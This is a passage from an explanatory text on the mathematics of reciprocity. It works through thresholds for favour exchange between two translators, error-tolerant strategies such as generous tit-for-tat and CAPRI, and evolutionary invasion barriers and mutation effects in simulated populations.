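The threshold rises because someone who already holds several chips must spend them before a new one brings any return. At p = 0.3, the translators could use two chips but not four. At p = 0.1, they could use only one.

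Always exchanging one chip for one favour is wasteful. In *Trading Favors*, Hauser and Hopenhayn (2008) let the exchange rate depend on how much credit a player has already built up, and let credit grow or shrink over time. Together, these changes allow considerably higher payoffs. In the best equilibria, a player earns less credit per favour as their credit grows. The debtor's position also improves while neither player does a favour, which Hauser and Hopenhayn call forgiveness.

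Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell argue that forgetting debts can help because it gives the creditor a reason to keep doing favours. Under strict one-for-one exchange, a creditor has no reason to do another favour before the last one is repaid. If credit shrinks after every quiet period, the creditor can protect it by helping again, so favours go both ways. They also found that when quiet periods are rare, it can be better to keep no accounts and let both players risk a breakdown in cooperation whenever nobody helps, because honest players seldom suffer this severe punishment.

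Kalla found another way to improve on trading one favour at a time, for cases where large favours are worth less per unit than small ones. At the lowest discount factor that sustains equal sharing in the example above, splitting each favour into two smaller ones and allowing a player to do both before any return raised the pair's joint payoff by about 4 per cent. In *Soft transactions*, Lau (2015) proposes a similar but looser rule, in which friends keep helping until the "soft debt" between them reaches a limit.

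### Agents that help according to past balances

Counting favours is a poor guide when they differ in size. Sen, in *Reciprocity*, gives the example of someone who once spent five minutes collecting a friend's photographs and now wants a two-hour lift to the airport. Tit-for-tat has no way of comparing the two. Sen therefore designed software agents that weigh the cost of each request against their past dealings with whoever makes it. An agent helps with probability

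1/(1 + e^((cost − β × average cost − balance)/τ)),

where the balance is everything the agent has saved through that partner minus everything it has spent on them. A higher β makes the agent readier to help strangers, and a lower τ makes its decisions more clear-cut.

If the translators used this rule, with β = 0.5, τ = 1 hour and an average cost of 4 hours, the first request would succeed 12 per cent of the time. After one favour in each direction, both would have a balance of 3 hours and would help 73 per cent of the time. After two in each direction, they would help 98 per cent of the time. The surplus from each exchange raises both balances, so both translators become more willing to help. A translator who helped once and got nothing back would have a balance of −4 hours and would help again less than once in 300 requests.

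Sen tested the rule on 100 simulated agents who delivered parcels from a depot and could carry one another's. The distance travelled fell by about a third when agents always helped, and by almost as much when they reciprocated. Tit-for-tat agents had slightly lower average costs than the reciprocators, but some did far more of the work than others. When a quarter of the agents were selfish, asking for help but never giving it, they did better than the reciprocators if there were few deliveries but worse if there were many. Each reciprocator was willing to risk a little on a stranger, so a selfish agent with few parcels could get enough help from the first favours of the 75 reciprocators.

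How well reciprocators do depends heavily on how much they risk on strangers, which Sen (2002) represents as β in *Believing others*. In groups with 500 deliveries per agent, reciprocators did better than selfish agents at β = 0.5 until about 80 per cent of the group was selfish. At β = 2, selfish agents did better whatever their share of the group. Letting reciprocators pool their balances sharply limited exploitation even at the higher β, but it also gave selfish agents a reason to lie about others. These lies did little harm when liars were few, but more once liars made up over half the group. Sen's remedy was for agents to believe only those who had helped them, which assumes that helpful agents are also honest.

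Sen's agents ask for help only when it would save them more than it costs the helper. They also agree on what a favour costs, and Sen doubted that cooperation would last between agents who disagreed widely about this.

### Partners who value help differently

Two partners may also gain different amounts from each favour. Let v_A be the net value to partner A of one unit of B's help, and s_A what A loses by giving one unit, and define v_B and s_B the same way for B. If each gives one unit per round, A will keep helping when w ≥ s_A/v_A, and B when w ≥ s_B/v_B. The exchange therefore lasts only if w reaches the higher of the two thresholds.

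If v_A = 10, s_A = 2, v_B = 4 and s_B = 3, equal exchange leaves A with a surplus of 8 per round and B with 1. A's threshold is 0.20 and B's is 0.75. If w is 0.5, B will refuse, and A loses its surplus of 8 per round because B gains too little from the exchange.

The pair can save it by changing the rate of exchange. Suppose B gives x units for each unit from A, and that costs and values rise in proportion to the amount of help. A will continue if w × x × v_A is at least s_A, and B will continue if w × v_B is at least x × s_B. The rate must therefore satisfy

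s_A/(w × v_A) ≤ x ≤ w × v_B/s_B.

With w at 0.5, any x between 0.40 and 0.67 will do. At 0.40, A has a surplus of 2 per round and B 2.8, while at 0.67, A has 4.7 and B has 2. Some suitable rate exists whenever the lower limit is no higher than the upper one, which means

w² ≥ (s_A × s_B)/(v_A × v_B).

Here w must be at least 0.39, the geometric mean of the two thresholds for equal exchange. As with the accounting condition, the partners do not need a common scale.

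Lowering B's contribution reaches the right rate but reduces the joint surplus, because each unit B withholds would have cost B 3 to provide and been worth 10 to A. The pair should have A give more instead, if A can. When A gives 1.5 units for each one from B, the rate is again 0.67, but the joint surplus is 10 per round, compared with 9 under equal exchange and 6.7 when B cuts back.

The help also has to be divisible. If B could give only whole units, the two might agree that A helps in every round and B helps with probability x, decided by a random draw. Whenever the draw required B to help, B would have to spend the full 3 at once. With w at 0.5, B would accept this only if x were at most 0.33, while A would still insist on at least 0.40. No value of x would satisfy both, although half a unit from B every round would.

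*Evolution of cooperation* (2016) mathematically models partners with different benefits and costs. It found that, under certain conditions, cooperation is more likely when the interaction lasts longer, the benefit-to-cost ratio is larger, and players respond more strongly to how much benefit their partner provides. An adjustable exchange rate requires players to respond to the size of the benefit, whereas plain tit-for-tat responds only to whether the partner helped.

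Prendergast and Stole ask which rate unequal barter partners would settle on. In their example, partner A values each unit of B's good 20 per cent more than B values a unit of A's. With money, the pair would produce 1.2 units of the better good for every unit of the worse one. When they trade rarely and have no money, they produce about 6 per cent more of the worse good than of the better one, because A has nothing else to offer and must supply enough of it to keep B interested. Barter reaches the same quantities as money only if λ/i is at least 2.57, compared with 1 for equal partners.

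The rate also depends on who can dictate terms. Prendergast and Stole consider partners who value each other's goods equally and trade so often that neither is tempted to quit. If one can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, that partner receives 1.26 units per favour and gives 0.79, although their joint surplus would be highest if each gave 1. The weaker partner's surplus falls to zero. The joint surplus falls by only about 6 per cent, so almost everything the weaker partner loses goes to the stronger one.

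## How much do mistakes raise the threshold?

The thresholds so far assume that nobody makes a mistake. In an action error, a player does something other than what they intended. For example, a translator who means to help may fall ill that week. In a misreading, a player helps and both players get their usual payoffs, but the receiver takes the help for a refusal. For example, a translator may spend four hours on a careful check and find little to correct, and the author may take the clean page for carelessness. Both errors can also run the other way, when a player helps by accident or mistakes a refusal for help.

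*Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* includes both kinds of mistake in a model of reputation. If an intended favour fails with probability e₁ and an observer misreads a move with probability e₂, the observer sees an intended favour as help with probability (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂. The last term covers the case where the two errors cancel out. With both error rates at 5 per cent, the probability is 0.905. From here on, ε is the chance that an action is the opposite of what the player intended, and η is the chance that the partner misreads it.

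### One slip between two tit-for-tat players

An accidental refusal, like a deliberate one, leaves two tit-for-tat players taking turns helping and refusing. Each translator then gains an average of 1.5 hours a round instead of 3. A misreading has the same effect when one player mistakes help for a refusal and refuses in return.

The players keep taking turns to refuse until the next error. If the player who was due to refuse helps by accident, both go back to helping. If the player who was due to help refuses, both refuse until another error starts them alternating again. An error by either player ends any of these patterns, so each lasts equally long on average. Every second pattern is alternation, and the others are split equally between mutual help and mutual refusal. In the long run, the players therefore spend half their time alternating, a quarter in mutual help and a quarter in mutual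 refusal, so they help on half of all occasions.

Rarer errors make all three patterns last longer but leave their shares unchanged. Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, give the same figure of one half for tit-for-tat as the error rate approaches zero. They give zero for grim trigger, because a single error ends the help. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, had already shown that tit-for-tat's performance gets drastically worse even at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

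These results assume that the partnership never ends, and a short one may finish before much goes wrong. With w at 0.9 and one mistake per hundred moves, two tit-for-tat translators would still help on 92 per cent of occasions.

### How strongly a partner must respond

Suppose a partner reacts only to the other player's last move, helping with probability p after help and with probability q after a refusal. For tit-for-tat, p is 1 and q is 0. Helping such a partner costs s now and raises the chance of getting help in the next round by p − q. It has no further effect, because the partner will by then be reacting to a newer move. With δ standing for the chance of another round, the discount on future payoffs or both combined, helping pays when

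δ(p − q) ≥ s/v.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) uses the term "degree of reciprocity" for how strongly a player's behaviour depends on the partner's last move. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player who always helps or always refuses. For the translators, s/v is 0.57, so even in an endless partnership, a refusal must lower the partner's chance of helping by at least 57 percentage points.

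Errors weaken this response. A misreading rate of η shrinks the difference that a player's move makes to what the partner sees by a factor of 1 − 2η. The partner's own action errors then shrink the difference in what the partner does by 1 − 2ε. The player's own action errors drop out, because they reduce the expected cost of deciding to help and the expected return in the same proportion. If the partner always intends to return help, so that p is 1, the condition becomes

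δ(1 − 2ε)(1 − 2η)(1 − q) ≥ s/v.

With both error rates at 0.05, the error factors multiply to 0.81. The smallest δ for tit-for-tat rises from 0.57 to 0.71, and the smallest ratio of v to s rises by 23 per cent at any δ. With both rates at 0.01, the smallest ratio rises by only 4 per cent.

Errors raise the threshold less if players sometimes fail to help but never help by accident. The factor for action errors is then 1 − ε instead of 1 − 2ε, if a failed attempt costs nothing. If the translator does the four hours of work and the file then gets lost, the factor is (1 − ε)², which is almost the same as 1 − 2ε at an error rate of 0.05.

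### How much forgiveness is too much

Generous tit-for-tat ends a run of retaliation by forgiving each refusal with probability q. If there are no further errors, one mistake leads to an average of (1 − q)/q retaliations, which is nine when q is 0.10 and three when q is 0.25. But the more often a player forgives, the less reason the other has to help. The table shows both effects for the translators when δ is 0.9 and both error rates are 0.05. The expected surplus assumes that δ is just the chance of another round.

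| Forgiveness (q) | δ(1 − 2ε)(1 − 2η)(1 − q) | Is this at least 0.57? | Smallest benefit | Expected surplus if both follow the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | Yes | 8.49 | 20.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.66 | Yes | 9.10 | 22.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.58 | Yes | 9.86 | 24.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | No | 10.32 | 24.7 |

Without errors, two translators who always helped could expect 30 hours. Under plain tit-for-tat, mistakes reduce that by a third, and forgiving one refusal in five recovers about 4 hours. Forgiving one in four would recover slightly more, but at these error rates, each translator would do better by always refusing once the other forgives more than 22% of refusals.

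If the partnership is endless and nobody makes mistakes, the limit is

q ≤ 1 − s/v,

or 0.43 for the translators. Molander's remedy for noise was likewise some unconditional generosity, in an amount that does not invite exploitation. Hübner, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas*, give the corresponding result for partnerships that may end. Generous tit-for-tat can sustain full cooperation once the chance of another round reaches c/b. At that point the room for forgiveness has shrunk to nothing. Their threshold for direct reciprocity contains no error term because only onlookers misread moves in their model. For players who rely on what they see of others' dealings, the threshold does depend on errors, through the same factor of 1 − 2ε, where ε is the onlookers' error rate.

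Errors also make it matter whether anyone would carry out the punishment, because without them nobody would ever need to retaliate. If q is 0.10, helping is better than refusing in every round, including the rounds in which generous tit-for-tat calls for retaliation. Each retaliation loses the translator about half an hour in expected future help. A translator would therefore do better to forgive everything, and the partner could start to exploit that. A translator is indifferent between helping and refusing only when q is at the limit of 0.22, so two translators who both forgive at exactly that rate have no reason to depart from the rule.

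### All the equilibria of this kind

Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, identify every strategy that responds only to the partner's last move and is a best reply to itself. They assume an endless game and payoffs that add up separately, as in the donation game. When the only choices are to help and to refuse, their theorem gives three classes:

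| What two such players do together | Condition | For the translators |
|---|---|---|
| Always help | p = 1 and q ≤ 1 − s/v | q at most 0.43 |
| Always refuse | q = 0 and p ≤ s/v | p at most 0.57 |
| Sometimes help and sometimes refuse | p − q = s/v | p − q = 0.57 |

The responsiveness rule explains why there are no others. If p − q is above s/v, the best reply is to help every time, so a strategy can be a best reply to itself only if it always returns help. If p − q is below s/v, the best reply is never to help. If the two are equal, every reply earns the same, so game theorists call these strategies equalizers. Action errors stop any player from helping with certainty, so equalizers are the only cooperative strategies that remain. This is the endless-game version of the result that a player can retaliate without lowering their own payoff only when forgiveness is at its limit.

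The theorem also covers games with more than two actions. Suppose a translator can skim a text in 2 hours, giving the author a net value of 4. A partner could answer a skim with a skim instead of refusing to help. Someone who always skimmed would then gain 2 hours a round, compared with 3 for full checks, so this response is enough to deter skimming. It would still be enough if the partner answered a skim with a full check up to a third of the time.

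### Win-stay, lose-shift

Some strategies repair mistakes without using randomness. Murase and colleagues found that, when errors are rare, only three of the sixteen deterministic strategies based on both players' last moves sustain full cooperation against a copy of themselves. The first always helps, and the second refuses only after both players have refused, so a player who always refuses can exploit either one forever. The third, win-stay, lose-shift, returns to mutual help after a single round in which both refuse.

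That single round is also the whole punishment. A player who refuses deliberately saves s now and loses the surplus of the next round, so helping pays when s ≤ δ(v − s), or

v/s ≥ 1 + 1/δ.

Refusing every time leads to the same condition, because a win-stay, lose-shift partner helps a permanent refuser in every second round. The right-hand side is never below 2, and the translators' ratio is 1.75. A translator who refuses saves 4 hours and loses at most 3, so win-stay, lose-shift fails for them at every δ. For the strategy to work, a check would have to be worth 11 hours in an endless partnership and 11.4 hours at δ = 0.9. Tit-for-tat works at a much lower ratio because the offender loses the full 7 hours when the partner retaliates once.

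Partners who trade more than one kind of favour may meet the requirement by treating the favours as a package. *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games* describes a strategy that helps in every exchange if the two players' last moves matched in each of them, and otherwise refuses in all. This strategy needs the total benefit to be at least twice the total cost. Suppose the translators also answer each other's phones, which takes 2 hours and has a net value of 6. The two favours together are worth 13 hours and take 6, so they meet the requirement as a package, although the checks alone do not.

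Another solution is to make it uncertain whether help will resume after a mutual refusal. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, state the conditions for all cooperative equilibria with one round of memory. If the translators follow win-stay, lose-shift but resume help after a mutual refusal with probability 0.75, the stoppage lasts 1.33 rounds on average. The expected loss is 4 hours, equal to the time the refusal saved.

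### Punishing for longer

A longer memory can lengthen the punishment without a random draw. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, studied "all-or-none" strategies, which help only if the two players' moves matched in each of the last k rounds. Win-stay, lose-shift is the case k = 1. After one player refuses alone, both refuse for k rounds and then both help again. In an endless game with rare errors, this is an equilibrium when

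v/s ≥ (k + 1)/k.

With discounting, the surplus lost over the k rounds, (v − s)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ), must be at least s.

| Rounds of punishment (k) | Smallest v/s, endless game | Smallest benefit, endless game | Smallest δ for the translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 11.0 | none |
| 2 | 1.50 | 9.0 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 8.3 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 7.8 | 0.59 |

As k grows, the smallest δ approaches 0.57, the threshold for grim trigger. One extra round of memory is therefore enough for an all-or-none strategy to work for the translators.

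To see whether very different strategies might do as well, Hilbe and colleagues checked all 65,536 deterministic strategies with two rounds of memory, at an error rate of 1 per cent. They looked for strict equilibria, in which a player who switched to any other strategy would get a lower payoff. At typical benefit-to-cost ratios between 1 and 10, they found eleven that sustained mutual cooperation. Four were equivalent to two-round punishment and four to win-stay, lose-shift. The other three were versions of win-stay, lose-shift that waited a round before punishing.

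Long punishments prevent a lot of help when slips are common, because accidents trigger them as well as deliberate refusals. If the translators make action errors in one move in twenty and never misread, two rounds of punishment are just too few to deter refusal at δ = 0.9, because the expected loss from refusing is 3.97 hours and refusing saves 4. Three rounds are enough, but in the long run the translators would help on only 72 per cent of occasions. Generous tit-for-tat, at its limit of forgiveness for the same error rates, would keep them helping on 86 per cent.

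### Spreading the response over several rounds

Memory can also make the response to a single refusal milder. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, retaliates only after two refusals in a row. It doesn't punish isolated slips, but a player can exploit it by deliberately refusing every second time. A translator who did this would average 5 hours a round instead of 3.

Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, calculated how tolerant such strategies can be. If a player counts the partner's refusals over the last n rounds, each refusal must lower the chance of helping by at least s/(nv). With three rounds of memory, the translators could help with a probability of up to 0.81 after one refusal, 0.62 after two and 0.43 after three. If the player also considers the order of the partner's moves, only certain averages of these probabilities have to stay within the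 limit. For example, with two rounds of memory, the chances of helping after "help, refuse" and after "refuse, help" can differ as long as they average no more than 0.71.

This spreads the punishment out without reducing it. Each refusal stays in memory for n rounds and lowers the expected help by s/n in each round, for a total loss of s. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber found that the successful strategies in noisy experiments with people did not retaliate for the first refusal.

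### Remembering who slipped

A player who remembers refusing by accident can help restore cooperation. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) proposes a strategy that remembers two rounds and normally plays tit-for-tat, but does the opposite after its own accidental refusal. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* traces how two such players recover. In the round after the mistake, both refuse. The player who made the mistake then helps while the partner still refuses, and after that both help. For the translators, the mistake and recovery take three rounds, over which each gains 3 hours instead of 9.

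Players who remember the last three rounds can recover faster. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) describes a strategy called CAPRI, named after its rules (cooperate, accept, punish, recover and defect otherwise). The wronged player refuses once, the offender accepts this by helping, and both then help again. CAPRI also returns to mutual help if either player helps after a run of mutual refusals, and it refuses in any situation the other rules don't cover. A slip and its repair take only two rounds, and each translator gains 3 hours in that time instead of 6. A partner could exploit a version with two rounds of memory by refusing, accepting the punishment and refusing again just as the other player returned to helping.

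CAPRI belongs to a class of strategies that Murase and Baek call friendly rivals. Two players who use such a strategy cooperate almost all the time when errors are rare, and a player who uses one never earns less than their partner in the long run. No deterministic strategy with one round of memory has both properties, but eight strategies with two rounds of memory do, as do about seven trillion with three.

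In an endless game with rare errors, friendly rivals need only a positive surplus, so the threshold is v > s, the same as without errors. The two players' average payoff cannot exceed the surplus from mutual help, which is 3 hours for the translators. If the partner cannot earn more than the friendly rival, the partner cannot earn more than 3 hours either, and so gains nothing by refusing to help. Simulations in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* are consistent with this threshold. Cooperation rates were high at costs of up to 99.7 per cent of the benefit when the minimum randomness in players' moves was one in ten thousand.

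Strategies that correct mistakes according to who made them are vulnerable to misreading, because the players must agree about what happened. Suppose two translators use contrite tit-for-tat, in which only an unprovoked refusal puts a player in the wrong, and one misreads the other's help as a refusal. That translator refuses in return, believing the refusal is justified, but the partner sees it as unprovoked and refuses in the next round. The first translator treats this as a new offence, and they keep taking turns to refuse because each believes the other is at fault.

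CAPRI's successors can recover from some misreadings. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* extends the same five rules to larger groups and argues that disagreements about the past disappear once everyone has been refusing for a while. The players must then wait for chance errors to restart cooperation, so misreadings have to be rare enough for the group to recover between them. Generous tit-for-tat avoids the wait because it forgives a refusal at the same rate whether it was deliberate, accidental or imagined.

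## How large must the benefit be for reciprocity to spread?

The thresholds so far apply to partners who already expect each other's help. But a translator who joins an office where almost nobody returns favours will spend 4 hours checking a new colleague's text and usually get nothing back. Reciprocity can spread in such an office only if the few partnerships that work are valuable enough to make up for all the unreturned first favours.

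Biologists study this problem with models of whole populations. Individuals meet in pairs and each pair plays the repeated donation game. A strategy becomes more common if the individuals who use it earn more than the rest, either because they leave more offspring or because others copy them. In the simplest case there are only two strategies, tit-for-tat and always defect. With the translators' numbers and w = 0.9, one player's payoffs over a whole partnership are:

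| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player uses tit-for-tat** | (v − s)/(1 − w) = 30 | −s = −4 |
| **Player always defects** | v = 7 | 0 |

A lone refuser among reciprocators gets 7 hours per partnership while the reciprocators get 30, and a lone reciprocator among refusers loses 4 hours while the refusers break even. Each strategy does better than the other once it is common enough, so reciprocators may be unable to spread among refusers even if they could easily keep refusers out once established.

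### The share of reciprocators needed to start

When partners meet at random, reciprocators and refusers can expect the same help in the first round, because nobody yet knows whom they are dealing with. The reciprocator spends s on a first favour and the refuser does not. After that, only two reciprocators who have met each other gain anything. Each of them can expect a surplus of w(v − s)/(1 − w) from the later rounds, which is 27 hours at w = 0.9. If reciprocators make up a share x of a large population, they do better than refusers when

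x × w(v − s)/(1 − w) > s, or x > s(1 − w)/(w(v − s)).

This minimum share is called the invasion barrier, and for the translators it is 4/27, or about 15 per cent. Reciprocators spread until they replace the refusers if their share starts above the barrier, and die out if it starts below. The barrier is 1.3 per cent at w = 0.99 and 57 per cent at w = 0.7.

Forgiveness raises the barrier because a forgiving player sometimes gives to refusers. If reciprocators forgive each refusal with probability q, the barrier is the same as for strict tit-for-tat with w(1 − q) in place of w. At w = 0.9, forgiving one refusal in ten raises the translators' barrier from 15 to 31 per cent, and one in five raises it to 52. Strict tit-for-tat is therefore better at starting cooperation among refusers, although generous tit-for-tat is better at keeping it going when players make mistakes.

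### Stability, risk dominance and the one-third rule

Nowak uses the payoff table to set three tests for reciprocity, each stricter than the one before.

Reciprocity is stable if a rare refuser earns less than the reciprocators around it. This requires (v − s)/(1 − w) to exceed v, which gives the threshold v/s > 1/w.

Tit-for-tat is risk-dominant if it does better than always defect in a population split evenly between the two. Adding up each row of the table gives (v − s)/(1 − w) − s > v, or

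v/s > (2 − w)/w.

The same condition applies to a single player who thinks the partner is equally likely to use either strategy, and experimenters have used it to predict how people play.

Nowak's strictest test concerns a single reciprocator in a finite population of N individuals, where luck plays a part. A newcomer whose strategy makes no difference to anyone's payoff still has a 1/N chance that its descendants or imitators will eventually take over. Nowak calls a strategy advantageous if a lone newcomer using it has a better chance than that. In a large population under weak selection, which means that payoffs only slightly affect who leaves offspring or gets copied, tit-for-tat passes if it does better than always defect when one player in three uses it. The condition is (v − s)/(1 − w) − 2s > v, or

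v/s > (3 − 2w)/w.

The share is one third rather than one half because the early stages of an invasion count for more. A newcomer's line must survive them to reach the later ones. The calculation weights the advantage at share x in proportion to 1 − x, and the average of x with those weights is one third.

All three conditions compare the cost of the first favour, s, with the surplus two reciprocators can expect from later rounds. That surplus must exceed s for stability, 2s for risk dominance and 3s for the one-third rule. For the translators, w must exceed 0.57, 0.73 and 0.80 respectively, which means partnerships must last more than 2.3, 3.7 and 5 rounds on average.

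| Chance of another round (w) | Smallest v/s to be stable | Smallest v/s to be risk-dominant | Smallest v/s to be advantageous | Translators' invasion barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | none low enough |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 89% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.33 | 15% |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.3% |

If the helper instead of the receiver does the 3 hours of reading, b replaces v and s + r replaces s. The three minimum values of w then rise to 0.70, 0.82 and 0.88.

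Nowak applies the same three tests to help between relatives, and each gives Hamilton's rule. When that rule holds, selection favours helping relatives however rare helpers are. But a reciprocator gains from its first favour only if the partner also reciprocates, so the benefit needed for reciprocity to spread depends on how common reciprocators are.

*Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives the payoff table of tit-for-tat against always defect for any prisoner's dilemma. Adding up its rows shows that tit-for-tat is risk-dominant when

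w > (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

For the translators this is 8/11, or 0.73 again. The formula includes the sucker's payoff S, but the condition for resisting permanent refusers, (T − R)/(T − P), does not. Suppose a translator who helped a refuser also missed a deadline and lost 8 hours instead of 4. Established reciprocators could still keep permanent refusers out at w = 0.57, since they almost never meet one, but risk dominance would require a w of 0.80.

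### Meeting one's own kind

Reciprocators need a smaller share of the population if they meet each other more often than chance would bring them together. Biologists call this assortment. It can arise when offspring stay near their parents, or when people copy their neighbours and then deal mostly with those neighbours. Suppose a player meets someone with the same strategy with probability α, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. However rare reciprocators are, at least a share α of their partnerships are then with each other, and they can begin to spread from almost nothing when

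α(v − s)/(1 − w) > (1 − α)s.

At w = 0.9, the translators need an α of only 12 per cent. At w = 0.5, where reciprocity alone fails at any share, they need 40 per cent. If nobody meets twice (w = 0), the condition becomes α > s/v, which is Hamilton's rule with α in place of relatedness, and they need 57 per cent. An α too small to remove the barrier still lowers it. At w = 0.9, for example, an α of 5 per cent lowers the barrier from 15 to 9 per cent.

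Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, developed a theory of how repetition and assortment work together. They found that adding a small amount of assortment to repeated games led to high levels of cooperation through conditional strategies. They think this combination describes human life well, since people deal with each other repeatedly and groups are fairly fluid but not random.

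*Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* gives a more general rule for weak selection. A single number, σ, represents the effect of who meets whom and who copies whom. The rule multiplies each strategy's payoff against its own kind by σ before adding up the rows. In a large, randomly mixing population, σ is 1 and the rule is the test for risk dominance. If σ were 2, the translators would need a w of only 0.45 instead of 0.73.

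### How reciprocity gives way to unconditional help

A population of only reciprocators and refusers stays cooperative once it has crossed the invasion barrier, but it may not if some players always help. Once the refusers have gone, reciprocators help everyone, so unconditional helpers earn as much as they do. Unconditional helpers can then become more common by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. When there are enough of them, refusers can return and exploit them.

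At w = 0.9, a refuser among the translators would get 7 hours from a tit-for-tat partner and 70 from an unconditional helper, while everyone else gets 30. Refusers therefore do better than the others once unconditional helpers make up more than 37 per cent of the population. In general the limit is 1 − s/(wv), which is also the highest rate at which generous tit-for-tat players can forgive refusals without letting refusers come out ahead. Averaged over many partners, a refuser does equally well whether every player forgives a third of refusals or a third of the players forgive all of them and the rest forgive none.

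*Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) simulated this cycle in a population of 100 whose members reacted to their partner's last move. Strategies close to tit-for-tat usually replaced the refusers. The population then drifted towards more forgiveness until refusers could return. Players helped 52 per cent of the time when the benefit was three times the cost, and 98 per cent of the time when it was ten times the cost.

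These figures assume that players deciding whether to copy someone can compare average payoffs over all partners and rounds. When they compared only the payoffs from their latest round, cooperation fell to 37 and 51 per cent. In a single round with a helpful partner, refusing to help looks better whatever the size of the benefit. Remembering two or three recent payoffs was enough to bring cooperation close to its earlier levels.

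Van Veelen and colleagues found the same weakness in a much larger set of strategies, including every strategy a finite automaton can play. Without assortment, their populations kept moving between cooperation and refusal, and refusal was substantially more common. They traced this to "indirect invasions", in which a harmless newcomer spreads by chance and then allows a harmful one to spread.

A population of refusers can also contain harmless newcomers, such as a player who refuses at first and then copies the partner. This player does exactly as well as the refusers, but will return help if someone else offers it. The symmetry between helpers and refusers disappears if complexity lowers a strategy's payoff even slightly. Always help then does slightly better than tit-for-tat among helpers, while always defect does slightly better than the copier among refusers. *In and out of equilibrium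 II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) shows that, under this assumption, always defect is the only evolutionarily stable strategy with a uniform invasion barrier, meaning a minimum share that every kind of invader would have to exceed.

### Ratios of two and above

Until recently, most simulations of reciprocity assumed that mutations were extremely rare. A mutation is the appearance of a new strategy, including when someone tries one at random. If mutations are rare enough, each new strategy takes over or disappears before the next one arrives, so nearly everyone uses the same strategy at any given time. This makes the simulations many orders of magnitude faster. In these models, players who remembered one round cooperated at high levels only if the benefit was more than about twice the cost. Win-stay, lose-shift needs the same minimum benefit to deter refusal.

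Players who react only to the partner's last move need an even higher benefit-to-cost ratio. LaPorte and Nowak (2023), in *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, explain this with a model simple enough to solve exactly. All residents use the same strategy, helping with probability p if the partner has just helped and q if the partner has just refused. A newcomer with a random strategy replaces the residents if it earns more against them than they earn against each other. If the residents' p − q is greater than the cost-to-benefit ratio, a newcomer that helps its own kind more often than the residents help each other can replace them, while if p − q is smaller, one that helps its own kind less often can.

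The outcome depends on the share of strategies that respond strongly enough for helpful newcomers to succeed. Among strategies that return help more readily than they forgive refusals, this share is (1 − c/b)². Cooperation is more common than refusal if the share is above one half, which requires b/c to exceed 2 + √2, or about 3.4. This threshold rises to about 4.4 when the model also includes strategies that forgive refusals more readily than they return help. The translators' s/v of 0.57 gives a share of only 18 per cent, so in this model they would refuse each other most of the time.

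These ratios apply to endless games, where a stable cooperative strategy exists at any ratio above 1. Populations in these models could cooperate at lower ratios, but they seldom reached cooperation or sustained it for long.

### What frequent mutation changes

In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) studied what happens when players try new strategies more often. Estimates from experiments suggest that people try new strategies far too often for the rare-mutation assumption to hold. In most of the simulations, each of 100 or 200 players played an endless donation game with every other player. In every generation, each player adopted a random strategy with probability u. Otherwise, the player compared payoffs with a randomly chosen member of the population, and the higher that member's payoff, the more likely the player was to copy its strategy.

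When mutation was very rare, players cooperated little once the cost exceeded half the benefit. With a mutation rate of 1 per cent, they still cooperated substantially beyond that point, and Tkadlec and colleagues report high levels of cooperation at benefit-to-cost ratios just above 1. For 100 players, the best mutation rates were 1 to 3 per cent when players reacted only to their partner's last move, and 3 to 5 per cent when they also remembered their own last move.

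Cooperation is highest at intermediate mutation rates. When mutation is so frequent that everyone picks strategies at random, players help half the time. As the mutation rate falls, cooperation first drops towards zero, because always refusing is the best response to random behaviour. At a rate of around 10 per cent, cooperation jumps to nearly complete, then declines again as mutation becomes very rare.

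To find the cause, Tkadlec and colleagues limited the strategies to always defect, always help, and a generous tit-for-tat that forgives one refusal in ten. The cost was 70 per cent of the benefit, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.43. Players helped about 90 per cent of the time at mutation rates between roughly 2.5 and 6 per cent. At rates below about 0.4 per cent, almost everyone refused almost all the time.

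Mutation helps generous players replace refusers. If we ignore unconditional helpers, generous players in this example start to do better than refusers when they make up 26 per cent of the two groups combined. Mutation keeps adding generous players, which makes them more likely to reach that share by chance.

Mutation also protects cooperation once it exists, because it keeps a few refusers in the population. Unconditional helpers do as well as generous players when nobody refuses, but they waste more help on refusers, so selection works against them. If two translators in a hundred always refused, an unconditional helper would lose only about 4 minutes a round compared with a colleague who forgave one refusal in ten.

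Another simulation supports this explanation. When Tkadlec and colleagues replaced the always-help strategy with a second copy of always-defect, cooperation was high at every sufficiently low mutation rate. Cooperation therefore suffered less when two of the three available strategies always refused to help than when one of them always helped.

### Larger populations

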